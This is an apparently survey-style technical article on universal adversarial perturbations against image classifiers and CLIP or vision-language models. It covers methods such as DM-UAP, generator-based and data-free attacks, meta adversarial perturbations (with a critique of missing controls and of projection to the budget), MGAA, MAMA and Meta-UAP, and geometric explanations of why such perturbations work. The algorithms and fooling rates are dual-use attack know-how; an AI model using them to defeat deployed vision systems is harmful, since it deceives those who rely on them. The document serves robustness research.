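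Zhang and colleagues' method, DM-UAP, makes the training problem harder on purpose. For each batch it first adjusts a copy of the network slightly so that the loss on the clean pictures falls. It then adjusts the pictures slightly so that their loss falls further. Only then does it update v to raise the loss:

maximise over v the average of L(θ*, x_i* + v)

θ* stands for the adjusted weights and x_i* for the adjusted picture. The permitted adjustments start small and grow during training. A perturbation that still works after these adjustments should depend less on the details of one network or one set of pictures.

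Zhang and colleagues ran all these methods on VGG-16 with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, and measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 test pictures:

| Method | Built from 500 pictures | Built from 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 26.67% | 75.36% |
| Batch gradient steps (Shafahi and colleagues) | 73.10% | 92.81% |
| SGA (Liu and colleagues) | 92.64% | 97.83% |
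| DM-UAP (Zhang and colleagues) | 96.78% | 98.43% |

The newer refinements gain a few points over plain batch steps with 10,000 pictures, but about 20 or more with 500. On GoogLeNet, DM-UAP reached 88.07% with 500 pictures. An attacker with plenty of pictures has little reason to do the extra computation, since DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG-16, compared with 28 minutes for plain batch steps. However, each perturbation has to be computed only once.

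### Networks that produce perturbations

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce the perturbations. Their "universal adversarial network" takes 100 random numbers and turns them into a perturbation v. The program scales v to fit the budget, adds it to a picture and gives the result to the victim model. It then uses the victim's gradients to change the weights of the generator, while the victim's own weights stay fixed. The loss to minimise is

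max(log p_c − log p_o, 0) + α‖v‖_p

where p_c is the probability of the label c that the victim gave the clean picture and p_o is the probability of the most likely other label. The first term falls to zero once the label changes. The second term favours small perturbations.

Because the generator never receives an image, each perturbation it produces has to work on images in general. Generating a new perturbation takes only new random numbers and very little computation. Varying the random numbers did not weaken the attack. The attacked CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 66.6% when they varied and 66.1% when Hayes and Danezis trained the generator on one fixed set.

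They wrote that the generator consistently outperformed the original algorithm, but their own results support this only for the ℓ∞ norm. Under that norm, the generator caused more errors on unseen pictures for all six networks they tried, though sometimes only narrowly. On ImageNet, the error rate of VGG-19 was 84.6% with the generator and 82.3% with the original algorithm. Under the ℓ2 norm, the original algorithm caused more errors on four of the six networks. These error rates include mistakes the networks made before the attack, which was about 29% of pictures for VGG-19.

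*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) uses a similar design in which the generator transforms a fixed random pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, this method reached 84.59% with 10,000 pictures and 57.82% with 500. Both rates are higher than the original algorithm's but lower than those of plain batch steps. Generators are therefore most useful for producing many different perturbations, for instance to train a defence.

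### Perturbations without pictures

All these methods need pictures like the ones the victim classifies, and an attacker may not have any. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, did without them. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each layer outputs a large set of numbers, its activations, that register features such as edges or textures. Mopuri, Garg and Babu fed the perturbation alone into the network and changed it to make the activations as large as possible in every convolutional layer:

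minimise −log(a_1 · a_2 · … · a_K), with ‖v‖_∞ < ξ

Here a_i is the average activation in layer i. A near-zero average in any one layer makes the whole product small, so the attack has to raise the activations in every layer. The attacker hopes these spurious activations will overwhelm the useful ones when v is added to a real picture.

With ξ = 10, the fooling rate was 81.59% on VGG-F but only 43.62% on VGG-19. The method had a weaker effect when Hayes and Danezis tried it, raising the error rate of VGG-19 on ImageNet to 41.1%, about 12 points above the rate on clean images.

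Part of the difficulty is that the perturbation's values lie between −10 and 10, while a real picture's run from 0 to 255. A pattern that strongly activates the layers on its own may have little effect when added to a much stronger signal. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore added random noise with the average brightness and range of real pictures during the optimisation. On VGG-16, a random perturbation had a fooling rate of 8.62%. The optimised perturbation reached 45.47% without the noise, 63.08% with it, and 77.77% when real pictures replaced the noise under the same objective. The noise therefore gave more than half of the improvement that real pictures gave. On ResNet-152 it gave a much smaller share. The rates there were 29.78% without noise, 37.3% with noise and 66.68% with real pictures.

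Other researchers looked for better substitutes for the missing data. The 2021 survey describes one method that first generates artificial pictures called "class impressions", and another that uses photographs from an unrelated collection.

Lee and colleagues took their substitute for training images from the perturbation itself. If a universal perturbation contains something like brain coral in one corner and a puck in another, pieces of it can serve as training images. At each step, their method, PSP-UAP, adds noise to the current perturbation v, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles each region and updates v to increase the activations they produce. It gives more weight to regions on which v has had little effect so far.

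With a budget of 10/255, PSP-UAP had an average fooling rate of 89.95% across five ImageNet networks. Its largest gain over the best earlier data-free method was on ResNet-152, where it reached 85.65% compared with 73.15%. On four of the five networks, it also beat the rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues originally reported using 10,000 real images. The best current methods that use images still have higher rates. DM-UAP, for example, averages 95.92% on the same five networks.

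The objectives of these "data-free" methods contain no real pictures, but the experiments did use some. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu used 1,000 photographs from another dataset to decide when to stop, and Lee and colleagues used ImageNet training pictures to help choose their settings. An attacker would also need the network's weights, since all these methods compute gradients through its layers.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

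Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate perturbations and scores each one by how many pictures it makes the network misclassify, minus a penalty if it is too large. It then mixes the values of high-scoring candidates, changes some at random, and repeats. After 64 rounds, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% for ViT-B/16, a network of the newer transformer type. But in their illustrated run, the misclassification score rose only from 0.52 in the first round to 0.55 in the last, and the search mostly made the perturbation fainter. They also measure perturbation size differently from the other studies, so their results do not show how genetic algorithms compare with gradient methods when the perturbations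 are equally large.

Other recent work applies the same batch method to a different kind of model. CLIP models represent a picture as a list of numbers instead of choosing from fixed labels, so Huang and colleagues use sign steps to make the perturbed picture's list as different as possible from the clean picture's. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also computes its perturbation on a CLIP model, but pushes every picture towards one chosen concept, and randomly rotates, rescales, shifts and flips the perturbed pictures during the optimisation.

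Two papers from January 2026 extend universal perturbations beyond single images. *LAMP* learns them for models that handle several images at once. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* attacks captions as well as images. Text has no colour values to shift slightly, so the universal change is a fixed word that replaces one word in every caption.

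## The meta adversarial perturbation experiment

A universal perturbation must fool the network without being adjusted, whereas a meta adversarial perturbation (MAP) only has to fool it after one gradient step. Yuan, Chen and Yu took this idea from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. MAML looks for initial weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps, using only a few examples. The initial weights need not do well on any task before those steps. In a MAP, the perturbation v replaces the initial weights, and each new image is a new task.

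Let L(v) be the loss when v is added to a picture. A universal perturbation makes L(v) itself large. A MAP makes the loss large after one more step of size α:

F(v) = L(v′), where v′ = v + α∇L(v)

### A start that fools nothing by itself

A small example shows how a useful start can be a useless perturbation. Take two pictures with two inputs each, a budget of 1, and these losses:

L_1(a, b) = 2a + b − 3ab

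L_2(a, b) = 2a − b + 3ab

L_1 is the loss from the earlier example of iterative attacks, and L_2 is its mirror image in b. Suppose the network misclassifies a picture once its loss reaches 3. Then no fixed perturbation can fool the network on both pictures, because the two losses would have to add up to at least 6, but their sum is 4a, which is at most 4.

| Attack | Picture 1 | L_1 | Picture 2 | L_2 |
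|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Universal perturbation (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 4 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| v = (0.4, 0) with no further step | (0.4, 0) | 0.8 | (0.4, 0) | 0.8 |
| v = (0.4, 0), then one sign step of 1 and projection | (1, −1) | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 |

At (0, 0), the gradient for picture 1 is (2, 1), so FGSM raises b, which is a mistake once a is large. At (0.4, 0), the gradient is (2, −0.2), so FGSM lowers b, which is correct. The same happens for picture 2 with the signs for b reversed. Starting at (0.4, 0) doesn't itself fool the network on either picture, but both gradients there have the right signs.

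Taking a full sign step from v = 0 is FGSM, so the best possible v cannot do worse than FGSM on the pictures used to construct it. The important questions are how much better it does and how much of the improvement carries over to new pictures.

### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm keeps one perturbation v and improves it repeatedly:

1. Take a batch of the construction pictures and add the current v.
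2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to v.
3. Take a trial step, v′ = v + α∇L(v).
4. Add v′ to the pictures in place of v, and compute the loss again.
5. Compute the gradient of this second loss with respect to v, tracing it back through the trial step.
6. Move v a distance set by a second step size β in the direction of that gradient, v ← v + β∇F(v).
7. Project v back into the budget.

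The algorithm then discards v′ and starts again from the new v.

Line 5 is where the method departs from a universal perturbation. Changing v affects the final loss in two ways: it shifts v′ directly, and it changes the gradient that determines the trial step. The chain rule accounts for both:

∇F(v) = (I + αH)∇L(v′)

I is the identity matrix, which stands for the direct shift. H is the Hessian at v, the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient's entry for input i changes as input j increases. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the Hessian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. Software can compute the product H∇L(v′) without writing out the table, but this takes extra computation.

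The example starts at v = (0, 0) with α = 0.5. For picture 1, the gradient (2, 1) leads to v′ = (1, 0.5), where the gradient is (0.5, −2). The Hessian has −3 in both off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so αH∇L(v′) is (3, −0.75) and the meta-gradient is (3.5, −2.75). Picture 2 gives (3.5, 2.75). The average, (3.5, 0), moves v towards the good start at (0.4, 0). The Hessian term contributes 3 of the 3.5, which represents the benefit of raising a so that the next gradient gives a better direction for b.

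### What a sign step removes

In the experiments, the one further step is a sign step, as in FGSM:

v′ = v + α · sign(∇L(v))

A small change in v changes the gradient a little, but it leaves the gradient's signs as they were unless an entry crosses zero. The trial step therefore stays the same, v′ shifts by exactly as much as v, and the Hessian term disappears:

∇F(v) = ∇L(v′)

This is the correct derivative wherever no entry of the gradient is zero. It still contains some information about curvature, because the attacker computes the gradient at v′ rather than v. But the formula does not account for the effect of changing v enough to flip a sign, and in the example the good start helps only because of such a flip. With α = 1, the sign steps from (0, 0) lead to (1, 1) for picture 1 and (1, −1) for picture 2. The gradients there are (−1, −2) and (−1, 2), which average to (−1, 0), so the update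 lowers a, away from the good start. With α = 0.5, the average is (0.5, 0), so the update raises a, toward the good start.

Meta-learning researchers often drop the Hessian term to save computation, and a MAP can still be effective without it. However, dropping it makes the method much more like an ordinary universal attack. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) builds universal perturbations with the same kind of batch steps as Shafahi and colleagues. When its inner step uses the sign of the gradient, the MAP algorithm is this same procedure with the gradient computed one step ahead. The natural way to test whether looking ahead helps is to compare a MAP with a universal perturbation, each followed by the same final step.

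### The experiment and its main result

Yuan, Chen and Yu constructed their perturbations from 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a budget of 8/255, for seven networks. Their results for ResNet50 on the test pictures were:

| Attack | Computation for each new picture | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95.4% |
| FGSM | One gradient, at the picture | 35.7% |
| Universal perturbation | None | 33.5% |
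| MAP | One gradient, at the picture plus v | 17.4% |

The MAP leaves about half as many pictures correctly classified as FGSM does. Both use a single gradient per picture, so the improvement requires almost no extra computation at attack time. The 17.4% was measured on pictures that were not used to construct v, so the starting point also works for new pictures from the same collection.

It is less clear how much information v needs from the pictures used to construct it. A universal perturbation constructed from 100 pictures is applied to a new picture unchanged, while a MAP is first updated with a gradient computed on that picture. Yuan, Chen and Yu also varied the number of construction pictures. The right baseline for such a test is FGSM, which corresponds to v = 0, because it requires no construction pictures and already reduces ResNet50's accuracy to 35.7%. Only accuracy below that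 level is evidence that v contains useful information from its construction pictures.

### Whose gradient does the work?

To test whether the perturbations were "model-agnostic", Yuan, Chen and Yu used the v constructed on each network to attack the others. The source network made little difference. On VGG-19, accuracy under attack ranged from 32.7% to 37.2%, depending on which network supplied v. With 10,000 pictures, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point, so the 4.5-point range is probably more than sampling noise. The attacked network made a bigger difference. Even the most damaging v left VGG-19 with nearly twice the accuracy that ResNet50 kept under its own MAP.

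These attacks used the target network's gradient for the final step, so they show only that a white-box attacker can reuse a starting perturbation built on another network and would not have to build a new one.

The small differences between sources have two possible explanations. The starts may exploit a weakness that all seven networks share, or v may contribute little and most of the effect may come from the victim's gradient. In the second case, almost any start would give a similar result. Testing a random start would distinguish between these explanations.

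An attacker without gradients could add v on its own, but v was meant to fool a network only after a further step. The attacker could also estimate the gradient from the victim's output scores. The simplest way is to change each of the 3,072 inputs slightly, one at a time, which takes 3,073 queries per picture, including one for the unchanged picture. Better estimators need fewer queries, but "one step" is still not a fair measure of the effort.

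*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) describes a learned starting point for attackers who can't get gradients from the victim. The method trains a generator that takes a picture and returns a probability distribution over perturbations likely to work on it. When gradients are available, PGD works better. With a ResNet-50 as both surrogate and victim, 100 steps of PGD succeeded on every picture, while the generator succeeded on far fewer. The paper argues that the generator learns properties common to many pictures, whereas a PGD perturbation tends to overfit the surrogate that produced it.

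### Four missing controls

Yuan, Chen and Yu compared their method with FGSM and with a universal perturbation. Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning v with the look-ahead objective, but four other comparisons would help to do so.

A random start takes almost no computation and needs no construction pictures. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* notes that random starts raise success rates most when an attack has few steps, and a MAP attack has only one. Shafahi and colleagues describe a one-step version called R-FGSM, which moves away from the picture in a random direction before computing the gradient. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which Yuan, Chen and Yu cite, compared two kinds of random start and two step sizes for adversarial training on MNIST. Drawing the start uniformly from the whole permitted range gave the largest improvement, and using the full budget as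 the step size did not seem to help by itself.

The second control is a universal perturbation followed by one FGSM step. It matters most for the meta-learning claim because the two construction methods differ little without the Hessian term. The universal perturbation for ResNet50 reduced accuracy to 33.5% without any gradient at attack time. If one FGSM step then lowered accuracy to nearly 17.4%, the look-ahead objective would have added almost nothing.

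A third comparison is two steps of FGSM from the unaltered picture, with a smaller step size and a new gradient for the second step. This would show whether starting from v helps more than computing one extra gradient. The fourth is PGD run until it stops improving, which would show how far 17.4% is from what a white-box attacker can achieve. The gap is probably quite large, given how much recomputing the gradient helped in Wang and colleagues' white-box test. In Doldo and colleagues' tests, successful PGD runs were typically so short that a better start could not have saved many steps.

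A white-box attacker could also combine the two baselines by trying both FGSM and the universal perturbation on each picture and keeping whichever works. If the two attacks failed independently, both would fail on about 12.5% of the test pictures, fewer than the 17.4% on which the MAP fails. The two attacks probably tend to fail on the same pictures, so the true share is likely to be higher, though it cannot exceed 33.5%. Checking the results requires extra passes through the network, but these take little computation compared with constructing v.

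An older experiment by Mopuri, Garg and Babu included one of these controls, a random start. They computed a universal perturbation on the small network VGG-F and used it as the starting point for computing one on a larger network. Compared with the random start, this raised the fooling rate by 2.49 percentage points on GoogLeNet, 2.37 on VGG-16 and 2.25 on VGG-19. Their optimisation ran for many steps, which gave it time to recover from a poor start. A learned start could well help more when only one step follows. But the experiment shows that a perturbation from one network can work as a starting point on others and still be only slightly better than noise.

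### Does the adapted perturbation stay within the budget?

The largest uncertainty concerns line 3 of the algorithm. Yuan, Chen and Yu state that they project v back into the budget, but they don't state that they also project v′, the perturbation they add to the picture. If v already uses the full budget of 8/255 and the further step is another 8/255, v′ may have changed some colour values by 16/255.

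In a hypothetical example with four inputs and all values in units of 1/255, v is (8, −8, 8, −8) and the gradient at x + v has the signs (+, +, −, −).

| Input | v | Gradient sign | v′ without projection | v′ with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | + | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | −8 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | − | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | − | −16 | −8 |

Suppose that the loss is linear and that moving any of the four inputs by one unit in the direction of its gradient raises the loss by 1. FGSM uses (8, 8, −8, −8) and raises the loss by 32. The start v alone leaves the loss unchanged, because the increases and decreases it causes cancel. After the further step, the unprojected v′ also raises the loss by 32, but its maximum change is twice that of FGSM. The projected v′ raises the loss by only 16.

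More generally, let q be the share of the gradient's total absolute size that belongs to inputs where v already has the right sign. With a linear loss, every value of v at its limit and a further step of 8, the increases relative to FGSM's are:

| Perturbation | Formula | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v alone | 2q − 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v′ with projection | q | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
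| v′ without projection | 2q | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

When the loss is linear, v′ never beats FGSM with projection, but without projection it does whenever q exceeds one half, because its effect is then the sum of the separate effects of FGSM and v. The ResNet50 results fit the case without projection, since two attacks each leave about a third of the answers correct and combining them leaves about half that many.

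However, the results do not prove that v′ exceeded the budget, because a network's loss is not linear. If the gradient at the picture is misleading, as in the two-input example, starting elsewhere can work better without exceeding the budget. A projected step is also shorter than an FGSM step. In the four-input example, FGSM moves every input by 8, while the projected step from v moves only inputs 2 and 3, so the gradient has to remain accurate over only about 71% of FGSM's distance in the ℓ2 norm.

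Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, worked out what projection does to a random start. For a start drawn uniformly from the permitted range, a sign step of size α and d inputs, they proved that the expected ℓ2 norm of the projected perturbation is at most

√d · √(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

With α = ε, this norm is about 82% of an FGSM perturbation's. Such a perturbation raises a linear loss by 75% as much as FGSM on average, because half of the input coordinates start on the side of zero that increases the loss and end at the limit, while the other half end on average halfway there. A projected random start, like a projected MAP, therefore weakens a one-step attack unless it leads to a better gradient.

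Whether a method projects can change its results a lot. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) compared adversarial training with and without projection after a noisy start. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, projection made the trained network significantly less robust. It removed part of the gradient step, leaving perturbations closer to plain noise. Their own method starts with noise of up to 2ε, adds a full step of ε and skips the projection, so a colour value can move by up to 24/255 before clipping to the valid range. Exceeding the 8/255 budget is legitimate here because they only train on these pictures. They test the finished network with 50-step PGD within the budget.

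Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that random starts help training because they make perturbations smaller. *SORA* (2026) objects that this cannot explain why de Jorge and colleagues' larger, unprojected perturbations work so well, and attributes the benefit to more varied perturbation sizes instead. The dispute concerns training and does not show what Yuan, Chen and Yu did, but a study of one-step attacks needs to specify how it limits the final perturbation.

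Someone might leave v′ unprojected while constructing v because projection clips values, and the derivative of a clipped value is zero. With projection, the outer update would receive no signal from any input that the trial step pushed past its limit. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* when they trained an attack through many projected steps. They projected the perturbation as usual but treated the derivative of the projection as 1. The same approach would let a MAP stay within the budget both during construction and in the final attack.

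One modified test would also separate the effect of the gradient's quality from the effect of the perturbation's size. If the final step is 16/255 and the attacker then projects, every colour value with a non-zero gradient ends exactly 8/255 above or below its original value, whatever v was. The perturbation is then the same size as FGSM's, and v affects only where the attacker computes the gradient. If accuracy were still near 17.4%, that would show that starting from v gives a more effective gradient. An alternative is to leave v′ unprojected and compare it with FGSM and universal perturbations that also have a budget of 16/255.

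Other learned or reused starting points do not settle the question, because they come from different algorithms. Examples include the patches in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), the stored perturbations in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) and the starting point for attacks on commercial models in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026).

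### Meta-learning across surrogate networks

Several attacks with "meta" in their names learn something other than a shared starting point. In *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, a different group, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), applied the look-ahead idea to networks instead of pictures. Their method, MGAA, computes a separate perturbation for each picture and is designed to make it transfer to other networks.

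The attacker collects several surrogate networks, ten in the experiments. In each round, the attacker selects six at random and uses five of them for a short iterative attack on the picture. The attacker then takes one more step from the resulting picture, using the gradient of the sixth network, and adds only that step to the picture as it was at the start of the round. After 40 rounds, the attacker submits the picture to a victim network that was not among the ten.

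The sixth network plays the part of an unknown victim. If J_A is the average-model loss on the five networks and J_B the loss on the sixth, the objective is to make J_B large after a step that raises J_A. For a small step this is approximately

J_B(x + α∇J_A(x)) ≈ J_B(x) + α · ∇J_A(x) · ∇J_B(x)

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients. It is large when they point the same way, so the objective favours pictures on which a step that fools the five networks also helps fool the sixth. In a MAP, both gradients come from the same network, and with a plain gradient step the corresponding term is the squared length of one gradient, so the objective favours starting points where the loss is still rising steeply. The MAP objective has no term that rewards agreement between networks.

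In MGAA's black-box tests, the attacker had no access to the victim's gradients. In targeted attacks on ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255, combining MGAA with DIM, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture, raised the average success rate on five such victims from 19.42% to 47.90%. Some victims resembled the surrogates. For example, the attacker had one version of MobileNetV2 and attacked another. The gains were also uneven, and the rate on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 rose only from 0.8% to 3.5%. The untargeted version took about 69 seconds per picture, three times as long as DIM alone. With the number of rounds reduced to ten, it took about as long as a standard 40-step attack and still had higher success rates.

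Yuan, Zhang and colleagues say that MGAA is only inspired by meta-learning, since it updates the picture and trains no extra model. Fang and colleagues (2022) use a similar method with fewer networks in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*. They make each task from an altered picture and an altered surrogate. To alter the surrogate, they randomly change how its gradients are computed without changing its predictions. They report a transfer success rate 12.85% higher than the best earlier method's.

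*Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) trains a new surrogate so that perturbations computed on it fool a set of existing networks. The attacker then computes perturbations on this surrogate alone. Ordinary surrogates are trained to classify, which doesn't guarantee that attacks on them will fool other networks.

### Learning the attack procedure

Yang and colleagues' Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) learns the rule for taking steps in an iterative attack. It replaces the sign of the gradient with the output of a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the current gradient and returns a direction. The rest of the attack, including the projection, stays the same.

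Training raises the victim's loss over the whole sequence of steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the ordinary PGD direction. To prepare the rule for unfamiliar defences, each training round splits the available defended networks into two groups. The method makes a trial update of the rule on the first group and tests the updated rule on the second. MAMA is meant to improve the step itself so that it works on new defences, unlike MAP, which is meant to provide a point from which one standard step works on new pictures.

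MAMA is a white-box method for testing defences, and Yang and colleagues compared it with strong alternatives, including AutoAttack. When they combined MAMA with a separate method for choosing diverse starting points, it left all 12 defended networks with lower accuracy than AutoAttack did. Part of that advantage may come from the starting points rather than from MAMA's rule for its steps, but an attack can use both improvements.

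*Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) combines MAML with a learned update rule to build universal perturbations from small sets of pictures. The method trains on several collections, then constructs perturbations for collections and network architectures not used in training. It learns the procedure for constructing v, and the finished v needs no gradient step on each picture. The method is therefore more useful than a MAP to an attacker who has few pictures and cannot compute the victim's gradients.

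### Meta-UAP and its plain ensemble

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning transferable targeted universal adversarial perturbations by sequential meta-learning*, also aim for a perturbation that works without a further step. Their method, Meta-UAP, uses several source networks to find a perturbation that makes many pictures receive one chosen label. An inner loop computes a targeted universal perturbation for each network in turn, taking the previous one into account. An outer loop combines the results into a single v. The method also adjusts the target label's scores so that no one source network dominates. Weng and colleagues report better results than existing ensemble attacks in both white-box and black-box tests.

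In 2025, Huang and colleagues included two variants of this method in their tests on nine CLIP image encoders. Both used the same three source classifiers, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ResNet50. The first variant was a plain ensemble, and the second added the meta-learning strategy. Success here means the relative loss of accuracy, in untargeted attacks:

| Dataset | Plain ensemble | With meta-learning |
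|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Food | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 73.5% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet | 30.9% | 28.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 28.5% | 25.8% |
| STL10 | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 28.4% | 26.5% |
| Average | 50.8% | 46.6% |

The plain ensemble did better on every dataset and on two tests of matching pictures with captions. Neither attack used gradients from the victim models, so the experiment does test transfer. It also tests the same method without meta-learning, a control that the MAP experiment lacks.

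This result does not contradict Weng and colleagues' results. They designed the method to produce a chosen label, while Huang and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy. The victim models also differed greatly from the source classifiers in architecture and training. Tuning v to what three ImageNet classifiers have in common may help against a fourth such classifier but hurt against CLIP.

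## Geometric and theoretical explanations of shared perturbations

A single perturbation can fool a network on many images only if the network's decision boundary is similar in some way near all of them. It can also fool other networks only if their boundaries resemble the first network's. Researchers mostly use geometry to explain why a perturbation works across images. To explain why it works across networks, they study what different networks learn from similar data.

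### How large the perturbation would be if boundaries were unrelated

If the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance r, the shortest way across is along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A vector whose cosine with the normal is c needs a norm of r/c to cross. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given normal, so random noise needs a norm of about √d · r.

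For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated a norm of about 20,000 for random noise, which puts the boundary at a distance of about 50. Their universal perturbation was only a tenth as large as the noise. They argue that if the boundary's orientation near one picture were unrelated to its orientation near the others, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise.

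Suppose k images each lie a distance r from a flat decision boundary, and the unit normals n_1, …, n_k to these boundaries are mutually orthogonal. The vector v = r(n_1 + … + n_k) moves every image a distance r along its own normal, so it reaches all the boundaries. Its norm is r√k, which grows to r√d when k equals the input dimension d. A vector with a tenth of that maximum norm can cover only a hundredth of the directions, or about 1,500 out of 150,528. Yet the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on most images, so either their normals lie mostly within a small set of directions or the boundaries are not flat.

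### Normals that share a few directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues investigated the normals of CaffeNet. For each picture x, they divided the smallest perturbation that changes its label, r(x), by its length to get a unit normal. They made these normals the columns of a matrix:

N = [r(x_1)/‖r(x_1)‖, …, r(x_n)/‖r(x_n)‖]

The singular values of N measure how much the normals overlap. The first singular vector is the direction with the largest sum of squared cosines with the columns, and the first singular value is the square root of that sum. Each later singular vector maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The normals (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) have singular values of 1.36 and 0.40 because both point mostly along the first coordinate axis. If two normals are perpendicular, both singular values equal 1. In a linear classifier with two labels, all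 normals lie along one line, so only one singular value is above zero.

The singular values of a matrix of normals to CaffeNet's decision boundary fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. To test whether the leading directions matter for attacks, the researchers drew a random vector with a norm of 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to compute those vectors, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector. Shared normals would also explain why an attacker can construct a universal perturbation from few images, since a small sample reveals most of the common directions.

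The 38% is still far below the 85% that the full algorithm reached on the same network with the same norm. Some of this gap is expected, because the algorithm searches for a good direction rather than drawing one at random. But the normals may also not capture something important about the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, later retitled *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*, worked out how far flat boundaries can take the explanation. They set every picture's distance to the boundary to 1. They assumed that the boundaries near pictures are flat and that one subspace of m dimensions contains nearly all of each normal, so that the part of a unit normal inside it has a length of at least 1 − ξ. They then proved that there is a vector v with

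‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e · m) / (δ(1 − ξ))

such that v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the pictures. Here e is 2.718. The theorem has to allow both signs because a vector that turns cats into trucks in a two-label linear classifier pushes trucks deeper into their own region. With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the bound is about 82 times the distance to the boundary.

In a linear classifier with L labels, the normal to each decision boundary is the difference between two labels' weight vectors, so the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, regardless of how many pixels the image has. In deep networks, the subspace typically has more dimensions than there are labels. With m = 1,000, the bound rises to about 261, which is not much better than noise. The researchers concluded that flat boundaries explain only part of the vulnerability.

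### Boundaries that bend around the picture

A vector at right angles to the decision boundary's normal never reaches the boundary if it is flat, but does if it curves around the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this positive curvature. In their quadratic model, with the boundary at distance 1 and curvature κ, such a vector crosses the boundary at a norm of √(1/κ − 1), which is about 10 for κ = 0.01 and 3 for κ = 0.1. If the boundary curves in the same direction around many images, one vector in that direction can fool the network on all of them, even if their normals are unrelated.

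The curvature theorem makes this precise under three assumptions:

- Every picture lies at distance 1 from the boundary.
- Around almost every picture, the quadratic model holds for all vectors up to the size of v, so a vector that crosses the model's surface changes the label.
- There is a subspace of m dimensions in which most directions are positively curved. For almost every picture, a random direction from the subspace has a probability of at least 1 − β that the curvature is at least κ throughout the plane containing that direction and the picture's normal.

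Some vector v with a norm of at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

then changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the pictures. The proof draws v at random from the subspace. The second term is roughly the norm needed when v is at right angles to the normal, and the first is an allowance for draws that point partly away from the boundary. Such draws become rarer as the subspace grows, so this bound falls as m rises, whereas the flat bound increases. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 31 for κ = 0.01 and 5.3 for κ = 0.1. A single vector is enough here, with no need to choose between v and −v.

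The theorem gives sufficient conditions, and the researchers then tested whether networks meet them. For LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they computed the second derivatives of the boundary function for 100 training images and averaged them. The leading eigenvectors of the result are the directions in which the boundary curves most on average. In the subspace spanned by a few of these directions, the average curvature was also positive around 1,000 validation images. Random vectors from this subspace, with a fifth of the norm that random noise needs, fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse than both.

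This is good evidence for the curvature account because the construction chooses the vectors using only curvature. The account would also explain the earlier findings that one network can have several nearly perpendicular universal perturbations and that retraining on some of them leaves others that work.

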